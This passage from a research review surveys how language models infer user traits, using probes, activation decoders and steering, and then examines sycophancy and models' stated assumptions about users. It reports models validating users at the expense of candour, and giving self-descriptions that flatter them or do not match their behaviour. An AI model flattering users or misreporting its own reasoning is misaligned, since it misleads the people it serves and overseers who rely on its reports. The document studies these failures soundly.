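where p(a) is the average probability that the answers assumed value a, and p_baseline(a) is the same probability with the empty prompt. Only about 20% of nearly 400,000 examples passed for Llama 3.1 8B, and 26% of a similar number for the 70B version. The margin is small and each estimate came from only two answers, so some examples probably passed by chance. But the baseline is useful on its own, since it gives the model's assumed audience for each question when nothing else is known about the user.

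### Decoders that answer questions about activations

A linear probe can read only the trait it was trained on. A *decoder* is a second language model that takes in the first model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced this approach, and Choi and colleagues adapted it to user profiles.

In one of their training examples, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers run the chat model on both and copy its activations from the user's question only, so that the decoder can't read the system prompt directly. They insert these activations into the decoder, which is a second copy of the model, in place of a row of question marks, and add a question such as "How often does the model think the user exercises?" They then train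 a small set of extra weights in the decoder so that it answers correctly.

The researchers trained decoders on 74 traits and held back six, including gender, age group and marital status. On most tests, the decoders identified the held-back traits about as well as or better than the chat model did when asked an open question. Decoders trained on all 80 traits also worked better on new kinds of conversation than linear probes trained on the same data. A developer who doesn't yet know which traits matter could therefore try many questions with a single decoder.

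The hardest test used real conversations from PRISM. Llama 3.1 8B's decoder matched the participants' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chat model directly. They also estimated the model's revealed belief about each user's gender by having it write a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary for the user, and kept only the conversations in which both implied the same gender. The decoder matched this revealed belief 73% of the time and predicted it better than a linear probe trained on the participants' real genders.

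Some of the decoder's apparent errors are therefore correct readings of a model that had inferred the wrong gender. But the decoder still missed the model's revealed belief in more than a quarter of cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, its accuracy on stated gender was 47%. That is better than asking the model directly, which was 26% accurate at best, but no better than guessing at random between male and female.

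The revealed beliefs are also uncertain. When the researchers asked the model for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the conversation. They found two usable prompts for gender in the 8B model, but none for other traits or for the 70B model. The 73% figure therefore covers one trait in one small model, and only conversations where the two unusual prompts gave the same result.

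### When reading works but steering fails

Researchers can also use a decoder to change the profile. If the chat model represents a user as a woman, for example, they adjust the activations in small steps until the decoder outputs "male". They then put the changed activations back into the chat model and check whether its answers change too.

Adjusting the user profile worked only with some decoders. One decoder read a single middle layer of the network and was about as accurate as one that read every layer. Adjustments made through the middle-layer decoder easily changed its output about the user, but had much less effect on the chat model's behaviour. Adjustments made through the all-layer decoder changed the model's behaviour for most of the traits tested. A decoder can therefore be accurate without reading the signal that the model uses.

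Choi and colleagues also ran a test in which they changed the chat model's activity without using the decoder. They traced which parts of the network contributed to its answers and found 14 neurons associated with France, 26 with India and 8 with South Korea. Amplifying the France neurons while the model read a message made it more likely to describe the user as French. The decoder's reading shifted in much the same way, although it hadn't been trained on such changes. This is good evidence that the decoder was tracking the chat model's inference, at least for those countries.

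A decoder is itself a language model, so it can make inferences that the chat model did not. If the activations show that a user mentioned kimchi, the decoder might infer that the user is Korean even if the chat model had not. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks used to test decoders, activations seemed to add nothing beyond the original text. A developer should therefore give a comparable model the text of each conversation and have it predict the revealed belief. If it does as well as the decoder, the activations have added nothing.

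A decoder also gives no evidence for its answers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by restricting the decoder to 16 concepts per token, which an encoder selects from a dictionary of 32,768. With enough training, this system identified gender and age about as well as a decoder with access to all the activations in a layer, although neither trait was in the question-answering data.

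People can inspect the list, but it may not be easy to interpret. In one example, the system prompt hinted that the user was male, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. The relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These names make sense as signs of a male user, but someone looking for a concept labeled "male user" would have missed them.

### Learning to read and write the profile together

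Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, train the reading and writing steps at the same time. They need no information about real users, because the model supplies its own labels. For each conversation c and trait a, they ask the model a multiple-choice question about the user, varying the wording and the order of the options. They average the results to get a probability for each option, written b_a(c).

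They then use two copies of the model and leave the weights of both unchanged. The first copy reads the conversation. A *read map* A compresses its activations h at the last token into a list of 128 numbers:

v = A h

For Llama 3.1 8B, this is 32 times shorter than the original list. The second copy never sees the conversation. It receives only the multiple-choice question, and a *write map* B adds the compressed profile to its own activations h′:

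h′ ← h′ + B v

If the second copy can now answer as the model would after reading the conversation, those 128 numbers must contain what it needed. Training adjusts A and B to bring the two sets of answers together. The loss is the average, over conversations and traits, of

KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b_i log(b_i / b̂_i)

where b_i is the probability of option i according to the full model and b̂_i is the second copy's probability. The loss is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose that the full model gives 70% to low income, 20% to middle and 10% to high, while the second copy gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss is 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

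Holmov and colleagues applied the method to 13 traits, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI. To change a trait, they subtracted the average profile for users with the original value from the average for users with the target value, then used B to write the difference into the model. The table shows how often this changed the model's multiple-choice answer to the target value, compared with steering the raw activations and with adding a random change.

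| Model | Learned profile | Raw activations | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Replacing the learned write map with a random one, and keeping everything else the same, made steering less effective for 85 of the 86 pairs of values tested on Llama.

However, the comparison is biased towards the new method, because training had optimised the write map to change answers to these multiple-choice questions, while the raw activations had not been optimised for that task. The paper also shows changes in a story and a film recommendation, but these are only examples. A fairer test would measure how often each method changes ordinary advice. The method also finds only the traits that researchers choose to ask about. Holmov and colleagues found that a model's inference about a user's intentions can affect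 whether it refuses a request.

Steering was also imprecise. When the researchers changed one trait in Llama, an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12 traits also changed, by their measure. Some of this may be reasonable, since income and education are related. But a developer who corrected the model's estimate of a user's gender might also change its estimate of their income, and therefore its travel advice.

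Yan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to stop one user trait from influencing film recommendations in conversations that hinted at two. Only seven of 18 attempts made films associated with the targeted trait significantly less common, and only three of those seven left films associated with the other trait unchanged. In Mistral 7B, they could remove the effect of gender without changing the effect of race, but in Qwen3 8B, removing the effect of race also reduced the effect of age. Changing one part of a user profile can therefore change other parts, so researchers should measure those too.

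### Probes that fail on ordinary conversations

Holmov and colleagues' most important warning is about the conversations researchers use to train probes. They made a set of prompts with stated cues. In one, the user mentions not having much money and then asks why people have to file tax returns. They trained probes on these prompts, then tested the probes on new prompts of the same kind and on conversations without added cues. The scores below are F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.34.

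| Training data | Tested on stated cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The probes trained on stated cues were nearly perfect in the kind of test many studies report, but barely better than guessing in the others. The results for Qwen3 and OLMo 3 were similar. A probe that can detect the statement "I don't have much money" apparently does not detect the model's inference that someone is poor. This is also a reason to be cautious about applying probe results from template conversations, such as Neplenbroek and colleagues', to ordinary chats.

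Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the gap. First, the label for a stated cue was what the cue said, while the label for a natural conversation was the model's own multiple-choice answer, so the probes were tested on a new kind of label as well as a new kind of text. Second, the "natural" set was unusual because over half of it was prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A probe for everyday use still needs to be tested on conversations from the people it is meant for.

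The choice of conversations also affects the apparent default user. Holmov and colleagues averaged the compressed profiles from their whole collection and read the result with their probes. For all three models, the average user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral, with good intentions. Confidence was high only for the good intentions. This profile averages the models' inferences over a particular set of conversations, whereas Choi and colleagues' empty prompt shows what a model assumes without any clues. The two methods can therefore give different defaults, such as Europe and the USA, without contradicting each other.

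### A lasting profile or a fresh look-up

A model's profile of its user might be a summary that it builds and updates as it goes, or the model might return to the original clues whenever it needs them. Both are possible because of a mechanism called *attention*. When the model processes a token, attention lets it draw on the activations it computed for every earlier token, which later messages can't change. Finding a trait in the activations at the last token doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities, since the model may only just have looked it up.

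*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) describes an experiment meant to separate the two possibilities in Qwen3 8B. Simulated users hinted at whether they believed a claim, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. They then talked about something else for three to six turns before returning to the subject with a neutral question. A probe applied at the end of that question identified what the user believed with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for a simple classifier based on the words in the conversation.

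The experimenter then prevented the final token from drawing on the user's first message. Accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among "true", "false" and "uncertain". A new probe trained under the same restriction did no better. The final token could still draw on all the messages in between, so the probe should have found any clear summary that the model was carrying forward in them. The model seems instead to have relied directly on the user's original words.

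The experiment doesn't rule out a summary that a linear probe can't read. It also tested an opinion expressed in one message, whereas clues to someone's age or education are usually spread over many messages. The experimenter couldn't reliably change the model's answers by steering the inferred belief, perhaps because the direction differed between claims.

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, provide stronger evidence from a different task. They studied eight models in conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and other services. Just before a model acted, probes could tell which service the user wanted and, less accurately, which kinds of requirement they had set. A probe could identify the exact requirement with 96% to 99% accuracy where the user mentioned it, but with only 18% to 31% accuracy three turns later, when the model was about to act.

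The models still had the details. When the researchers supplied the name of a requirement, such as the price range of a hotel, the probe's accuracy rose to between 62% and 94%. This suggests a mixture of the two possibilities, in which the model has a rough outline of the request available when it acts and looks up the details as needed. A user profile might work the same way. A model could carry forward a general impression that the user is a beginner and return to an earlier message to find out which terms they know. Nobody has yet shown this for traits such as age or expertise.

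### How quickly the profile changes

A profile can go out of date when a user corrects a false impression, or when someone else starts typing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a small test of the second case with Llama 3.2 3B. Each of 96 conversations began with two messages from a user in one age group and continued with three from a user in another. In half of them, the first person announced the change, for example by saying that they had to go to bed and their mother was taking over. In the other half, the subject changed without an announcement, as when a conversation moved from a teddy bear that might be a pirate to a memo about project deadlines.

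The experimenter counted how many turns a probe took to identify the new user's age group. When the first person announced the change of user, the probe switched almost at once. Without an announcement, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age. In one unannounced change from a child to an adult, the probe still gave "adolescent" after the adult's second message.

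That example suggests a problem with the measurement. The probe seemed to switch fastest when the new user was an adolescent, but it may also output "adolescent" for a mixture of childish and adult messages. The count also stopped the first time the probe was right, so it would have missed any later return to the old age group. And the probe learned from the same kind of stereotyped conversations that a text classifier can sort without access to a model's internals.

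An old estimate can still influence a model even after the model has formed a correct new one. In Dokme and Heck's study, after a user changed a requirement, probes could still read the old value where the user had first mentioned it, and both values influenced the model's behavior. At first, the models relied more on the new mention. Four turns later, four of the eight models relied more on the old one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

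Models sometimes acted on an outdated requirement, and some of these errors came directly from its original mention. Hiding that mention corrected 17 of 28 errors in a Qwen model and 47 of 121 in a Llama model. Hiding unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%.

If traits behave like booking requirements, a correction such as "I'm actually a nurse" adds a new clue without removing the old ones, and the earlier impression could return later in a long chat. A researcher could test this with a conversation in which a child writes the first few messages and an adult writes the rest, ending with a question about treating a fever. The researcher would then compare the answer with one from a conversation containing only the adult's messages. If the answer is simpler when the child's messages are present, they are still affecting it, even if a probe classifies the user as an adult. The researcher could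 then block the model from using those messages while it writes the answer, to see whether it is looking them up directly.

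## Asking the model what it has assumed

Probes and decoders need access to a model's internals, but anyone can ask a chatbot what it has assumed about them. This rarely works for sensitive traits. The models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested almost never named the race or gender that a user's interests suggested. Models answer more readily when asked what they think the user wants from the conversation, and assumptions about this can matter just as much. For example, a model may assume that someone who asks "Did I do something wrong?" wants comfort, or that they want an honest verdict.

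Comforting a person who wanted a verdict is a form of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or affirming users at the expense of accuracy or candour. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, propose that models often do this because they wrongly assume that the user wants reassurance. They use the term *Verbalized Assumptions* for what a model says about the user when prompted to do so.

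### Three pictures or nine scores

In the open version of the method, the model gives its three most likely descriptions of the user before it replies, with a probability for each. For a message from a delivery worker who parked in spaces reserved for groups such as pregnant women, GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the user was annoyed by excessive reserved parking, 30% that they suspected they were wrong but wanted reassurance, and 20% that they resented social rules.

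In the scored version, the model rates nine assumptions from 0 to 1 and explains each rating. Five come from a psychological classification of support: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information and guidance, and practical help. The other four are that the user wants validation, wants objectivity, is right, and knows more about the situation than the model does.

Cheng and colleagues used six sets of messages. Three were about personal matters: 3,027 requests for advice, 800 messages about conflicts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters in the wrong. The other three were trivia questions, questions containing false beliefs about cancer, and ordinary chats. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 3 models and five from the Qwen 2.5 family. The models with fewer than 7 billion parameters couldn't reliably produce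 the required format.

For the open version, the researchers sampled 500 messages from each set. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase on all three personal sets, appearing in 12% to 16% of answers. On the Reddit posts it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini's. The common phrases for ordinary chats were mostly about creative writing.

These answers could be accurate, since many people who post about a quarrel want reassurance. To check the open answers, people read 90 messages and chose the best of three assumptions, which the model had ranked first, fifth and tenth. They chose the top-ranked assumption more than 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. They rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's best assumptions at 4.3 out of 5, and those of Gemini and Llama 70B at 3.7. The models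 therefore produced plausible assumptions but were not very good at ranking them.

For the scored version, three annotators rated the same messages on all nine assumptions. Given a message the annotators rated high on an assumption and one they rated low, the largest models scored the first higher about 72% of the time. The annotators were also guessing from the text, so this figure measures agreement with other readers, not with the people who wrote the messages.

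### Steering with the stated assumptions

To test whether these assumptions affect replies, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the scores from a model's activations averaged over the user's message. They steered Llama 70B and Llama 8B along each probe's direction. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

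Each assumption had seven probes because the researchers combined the two steered models with scores from different models. The table shows how many of the seven significantly raised or lowered emotional validation when the researchers strengthened the assumption.

| Assumption about the user | Predicted effect on sycophancy | Raised validation | Lowered validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | More | 7 | 0 |
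| Wants companionship | More | 7 | 0 |
| Wants to belong | More | 7 | 0 |
| Wants validation | More | 6 | 0 |
| Knows more than the model | More | 6 | 1 |
| Is right | More | 2 | 0 |
| Wants information and guidance | Less | 0 | 7 |
| Wants practical help | Less | 2 | 2 |
| Wants objectivity | Less | 0 | 0 |

Most of the predictions about what the user wants were confirmed, but the one about objectivity was not. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted an objective view had no significant effect on validation, and with six of the seven probes it made the replies more indirect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective reply is more opinionated and so more direct. A developer who tries to reduce flattery by telling a model that users want objectivity might therefore get more hedging.

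Many of the correlations between steering strength and validation were 0.96 or higher, but these are rank correlations over a few strengths. A value of 1 means that validation rose at every step, even if only slightly. The effect on framing was small, and steering did little to correct false beliefs about trivia or cancer, perhaps because it can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. The steering largely preserved the quality of the replies. An automatic quality score fell by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% when the researchers steered with probes trained directly on sycophancy ratings.

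The validation scale also counts phrases such as "I am sorry to hear this", which can be part of an honest answer, so some of the reduction from steering may be a loss of warmth rather than a gain in candour. *FIGS* (2026) attempts to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy.

A model can also assume that users want validation without giving it to them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3 32B on invented articles about why people use AI, then repeated both versions of the method on 300 requests for advice. The copy trained on articles about users who exploit others was more likely to report that users wanted validation rather than objectivity, yet its replies were the least sycophantic. When someone didn't want to help her husband negotiate a car repair, it described her as using the task for "emotional leverage".

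In the original Qwen model, the stated assumptions correlated only weakly (0.31) with validation in the reply. In the copy trained on exploitative users, the correlation was −0.02. Cheng and colleagues had found an average correlation of 0.62 between validation in the reply and the assumption that users want emotional support. The effect of an assumption apparently depends on what else the model has learned about its users.

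### Do people want something different from an AI?

Cheng and colleagues argue that the assumption arises because people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person, but models learned from conversations between people and don't adjust for the difference.

They tested the first part with 50 of the Reddit posts and 48 pairs of questions. One question in each pair was worded to seek reassurance ("This headache is probably nothing, right?") and the other was a neutral question about the same subject. One group of participants judged what kind of support the asker was seeking. Another group imagined asking an AI the question and chose the kind of support they would expect. For the reassurance-seeking questions, the first group chose emotional support or reassurance 94% of the time and the second group 58%. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The groups did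 not differ significantly on the neutral questions.

But the two groups answered different questions. One judged what a stranger wanted, and the other predicted what they themselves would get. A person could want comfort from a chatbot but expect facts because they think facts are all it can offer. In a follow-up with more closely matched wording, annotators read text described as either "a message" or "a user message to an AI" and inferred what the writer wanted. They again saw more demand for information and practical help when the message was to an AI, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Even with an AI, more than half of the answers for the Reddit posts and the reassurance-seeking questions were emotional support or reassurance, so a model that assumed people expected such support would have matched most of them.

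Other studies found more mixed preferences. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal problem. People valued emotional support and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), but valued information equally from both. In another experiment, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best.

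Users also want different things from an AI, so no single assumption about what they want will suit them all. Some people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) went to an AI for an objective view because their friends always took their side. But in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who chose to share their feelings with an AI expected almost as much emotional support from it as from a person.

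The second part of the explanation, that models learned the assumption from human conversation, has weaker support. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' advice with human answers to the same questions, and found that the models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases and the humans in 22%. If models had simply copied human advice, they should have comforted people much less. The paper also found that the preference data used in post-training rewards sycophantic answers, which makes post-training at least as likely a cause. However, the human advisers may have been blunter than a friend would be, and models learn from many kinds of conversation.

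Two experiments would help separate these causes. A researcher could give a model the same message twice, labeled once as a text to a friend and once as a message to an AI, and ask each time what the writer wants. Similar answers would support the claim that models don't adjust for the recipient. The researcher could also compare a pre-trained network with its assistant version. If only the assistant version leaned towards validation, post-training would be the more likely cause.

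### Recognising what someone wants without acting on it

A model may also correctly represent what a user wants and still give them something else. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied people who share something they have made, some wanting recognition and others a critical evaluation. Each pair of test messages differed only in the opening, where one sender was proud of the work and the other asked for blunt criticism. Both messages ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

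In all six models tested, linear probes were about 100% accurate at identifying which of the two the sender wanted. A classifier that used only the words scored 48% on phrasings it had not seen, so the probes were not just detecting particular words. They also worked on two pre-trained networks, which suggests that models learn this distinction in pre-training. When the sender only implied what they wanted, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present, the probes were still 87% to 95% accurate.

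Three of the models often did not act on this information. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave it without unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time. The other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. Steering the first three towards recognition raised their rates to between 85% and 98%. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe was already fully accurate at layer 24, but steering worked only from about layer 28, so the information seems to be present a few layers before it can change the reply.

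Steering also suppressed criticism that people had asked for, cutting the rate of such criticism from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. An explicit instruction in the prompt worked about as well as steering, at 93% for Qwen 2.5 3B. But a vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered that model's rate from 65% to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model took this as permission to help.

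In these errors, the models criticized people who wanted praise, which is the opposite of flattery. The errors still complicate the view that sycophancy comes from a mistaken assumption, because correcting the assumption won't help if the model doesn't act on it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar gap in some people, who can identify what someone else believes but can't use it to predict what that person will do. *BASIS* (2026) reports that having models explicitly use the mental states they infer generally improves their results on tasks. Kwon's result suggests that a prompt that asks the model for an inference should also state what to do with it.

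### How far to trust the answer

A model that has to give three descriptions of the user will give three, even if none of them affected its reply. The model may have come up with a reasonable interpretation of the message only because someone asked for one.

Some of Cheng and colleagues' results fit this possibility. If stated assumptions came from special access to a model's own internals, its own scores should be by far the best labels for a probe on its activations. But probes on Llama 70B separated high from low scores almost as well with GPT-4o's scores (0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) or Gemini's (0.81) as with Llama 70B's own (0.85). For probes on Llama 8B, its own scores were the worst of the four sets (0.72), and the scores that the larger Llama 70B gave the same messages were the best (0.81).

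The researchers also checked whether steering an assumption changed what the model reported about it. The report shifted as expected for 17 of 27 probes on Llama 70B and 15 of 36 on Llama 8B. Stated assumptions are therefore connected to the directions that change the replies, but not reliably enough for asking the model to replace testing its behaviour.

Models have similar trouble describing themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same question about AI agents in general. They also described themselves more favourably than a typical agent. Predicting one's own behaviour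 is different from reporting on a user, but models might similarly fail to report unflattering assumptions.

Models can accurately report at least some kinds of information. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to make choices based on randomly generated preferences. Early in training, it scored 0.82 for its choices but only about 0.25 for how faithfully it reported the preferences behind them. The scores later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report its preferences. A model can therefore use information to make good choices before it can describe that information accurately.

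Asking the model a question can also change what the question is meant to measure. Cheng and colleagues found that replies were at least as sycophantic when the model first had to score the user, so here too the question should be asked in a separate copy of the conversation.

Waiting for a model to mention its assumptions unprompted isn't a good alternative to asking, since Claude's reasoning rarely mentioned users even when their names had changed its answers. Decoders make asking unnecessary, and in Choi and colleagues' tests they often did at least as well as open questions. For a closed model, though, the best option is to compare its stated assumptions with its behavior.

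### Checking the answer against behaviour

Suppose a user writes: "I promised to lend my flatmate £300 for the rent, then backed out the night before it was due. She's furious. Did I do something wrong?" A candid reply would include the judgment that backing out so late was unfair, even if it also comforted the user. A tester can count the replies that include this judgment.

The check has four steps:

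1. Collect replies to the question alone, each in a fresh chat.
2. In separate chats, have the model score how much the user wants validation, several times and with varied wording.
3. Collect replies with an instruction to assume that the user wants validation, and others with an instruction to assume the opposite.
4. Collect replies in which the model scores the user first, to see whether asking changes the answer.

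Cheng and colleagues tested their probes with pairs of opposite instructions like those in the third step. The user's own words must stay the same throughout, because the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* found that phrasing affects how sycophantic a model is. The results in the table are invented.

| Condition | Replies out of 100 that call the late withdrawal unfair |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 28 |
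| "Assume the user is seeking validation and support." | 18 |
| "Assume the user is not seeking validation or support." | 82 |
| Model scores the user first | 12 |

The scale used earlier for reading levels also works here. The ordinary replies are (28 − 18) / (82 − 18) = 0.16 of the way from the validation end to the other end, so the model mostly answers as if the user wanted validation. An average stated score of 0.8 for validation would be consistent with this behaviour. If the stated score is 0.2 instead, the behaviour is the better guide to what the user will get.

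The last row shows why the steps need separate chats. Scoring the user first cut the number of candid replies from 28 to 12, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 50. A tester who looked only at the replies that followed scoring would have overestimated how sycophantic the model normally is.

The two instructions might also have made almost no difference, with 25 candid replies under one and 30 under the other. The model would then be writing soft replies whatever it assumed about this user, more likely because of a general habit from training. The tester could still get a stated score of 0.8, but the score would explain very little about why the replies were soft.

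Agreement on one question could be luck, so the tester should repeat the check on 20 or 30 questions and see whether higher stated scores go with replies closer to the validation end. As with decoders, a second model should score the same messages, to check whether the first model's report adds anything that can't be inferred from the messages alone.

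## Choosing what the model should assume

A test like the one about the flatmate's rent can show that a model assumed something about the user and that this changed its answer. Someone then has to decide what the model should assume instead. Developers influence this through training, operators (the businesses that build products on a model) through the system prompt, and users through what they write. The model can assume one default reader, or write answers that several kinds of reader can use. It can also ask the user, guess from the message, or rely on a profile stored from earlier chats.

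### Where the best average answer fails

The simplest choice is to assume a fixed default reader. Everyone who asks the same question should then get much the same answer, which a developer can check in advance. The obvious default is to give the answer that does best on average across everyone who might have sent the message. In the fever example, where 70% of readers were lay people, 25% students and 5% clinicians, that was the plain answer, although clinicians rated it only 0.2.

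The average can also hide a serious risk to a few readers. Rest and fluids are enough for most people with a fever, but a baby under three months old with a temperature of 38°C needs urgent medical attention. Suppose a sentence with this warning raises the answer's rating by 0.5 for parents of young babies and lowers it by 0.01 for everyone else, who must read past it. The sentence improves the average only if those parents make up more than about 2% of readers. If they make up 1%, a developer who maximised the average rating would leave the warning out.

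The problem is partly the rating scale, because a scale from 0 to 1 can't show how much worse a missed infection is than an unnecessary sentence. If the developer counted the benefit to those parents as 50 instead of 0.5, the sentence would be worth including for the sake of one reader in 5,000. Changing the scale won't help the clinicians, though. The plain answer doesn't harm them much, so it will remain the best default, and they need a way to get a different answer.

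The best default also depends on where the answer will appear. In the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) gave the example of a request for code with no other context. A student might want a chatty explanation with the code, but a program that runs whatever the model returns needs code alone and would fail on the first line of chat. OpenAI set defaults that developers and users could override. This helps users with unusual needs only if they know that a different answer is available.

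### One answer for several readers

A layered answer begins with what every reader needs and then adds labeled parts for particular readers. For the fever question, it might read:

> A fever is a rise in body temperature, usually because your immune system is fighting an infection. A baby under three months old with a temperature of 38°C or more needs urgent medical help. Immune cells release substances that make the brain aim for a higher body temperature. In clinical terms, pyrogenic cytokines increase prostaglandin E2 synthesis, which raises the hypothalamic set point.

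The table adds invented ratings for a layered answer to the earlier ones.

| Answer | Lay | Student | Clinician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Technical | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Layered | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The layered answer has a slightly lower average than the plain one, but no group rates it below 0.7. A developer who cared only about the average would choose the plain answer, while one who wanted to avoid failing any group would choose the layered one. Lay readers lose little with the layered answer because the plain part comes first and they can stop there.

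OpenAI now recommends something similar. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version tells models to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question when they can. This works well for questions about law, where a model can give the rule for each of two or three likely countries. But it conflicts with instructions to be brief. When Wang and Suresh told models to give only their best answer, the models assumed the United States far more often.

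Layering is a poor choice when the reader can't skip ahead, as with a voice assistant, or when the user will send the text to someone else. It also gives every reader the same information, so a service that wants to tell adults things it withholds from children can't put both versions in the same answer.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking the user is useful only if the reply could change the answer. Let p(u) be the probability that the reader is of kind u, r(y, u) the rating that such a reader would give answer y, and c the cost of having to reply to a question first. The value of asking is then

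Σ over u of p(u) · max over y of r(y, u) − max over y of Σ over u of p(u) · r(y, u) − c

The first term is the average rating if the model learns who is asking and gives each reader the better of the plain and technical answers. The second is the average for the best single answer.

For the fever question, the first term is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.85, and the second is 0.79. Asking is worthwhile only if the inconvenience to the average user is less than 0.06, which is unlikely for someone who wanted a quick reply. On a hospital website where half the readers are lay people and half are clinicians, the best single answer would average 0.6, and knowing the reader would raise this to 0.9, so asking could be well worthwhile. The layered answer would average about 0.78 there without a question, so asking is better only if the inconvenience is below about 0.12.

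Uncertainty about the user is therefore not enough to justify a question. A model may be unable to tell whether a child or a chemist is asking for the boiling point of water, and still have no reason to ask. The case for asking is strongest when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's new Model Spec in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically, but checks with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed. The user can answer in a few seconds, whereas a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

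The formula also depends on the user answering accurately and the model making good use of the reply. "Are you an expert?" is a weak question on both counts. Students in Park and colleagues' study rated their expertise differently from one question to the next, even within a subject, and some people will claim a profession to get a fuller answer. The model could instead ask, "Do you want to know how fevers work, or what to do about one?", which requests the information it needs without asking who the user is.

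A model can also answer first and then ask a clarifying question, which users can ignore if they already have what they need. To compare these approaches, an operator could randomly assign ambiguous requests to a version that never asks, one that asks first, and one that answers and then asks. The operator should record how many people leave without replying and how satisfied the rest are. Otherwise, a version that drives away impatient users could look like the best.

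### What OpenAI has written about guessing

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on using context. According to Cornelißen, style should now depend more on what users prefer. With less left to a fixed default, the accuracy of the user profile matters more.

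OpenAI limits what a model may do with a guess. The model should distinguish between what a user said and what it inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from someone with the same or greater authority.

This last rule protects users who ask for technical detail when the model assumes they are beginners. But operators have more authority than users, so the rule could also preserve an operator's mistake. In the informal test, for example, DeepSeek was instructed to use very simple words for young children, but the user was an adult asking about maternity leave.

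OpenAI also warns against overruling users for their own good. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it argues that a model undermines people's agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If someone is about to send an angry e-mail, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it should not act as if they had already changed their mind. By the same reasoning, a model can comfort a user who seems to want it, but that guess doesn't justify withholding the verdict they asked for.

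Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. He contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Testers can more easily check whether a model followed a rule, such as putting explicit instructions before inferred preferences, than whether it showed good character. But rules help less in situations their authors didn't foresee, and these often come up when a model has to guess about strangers.

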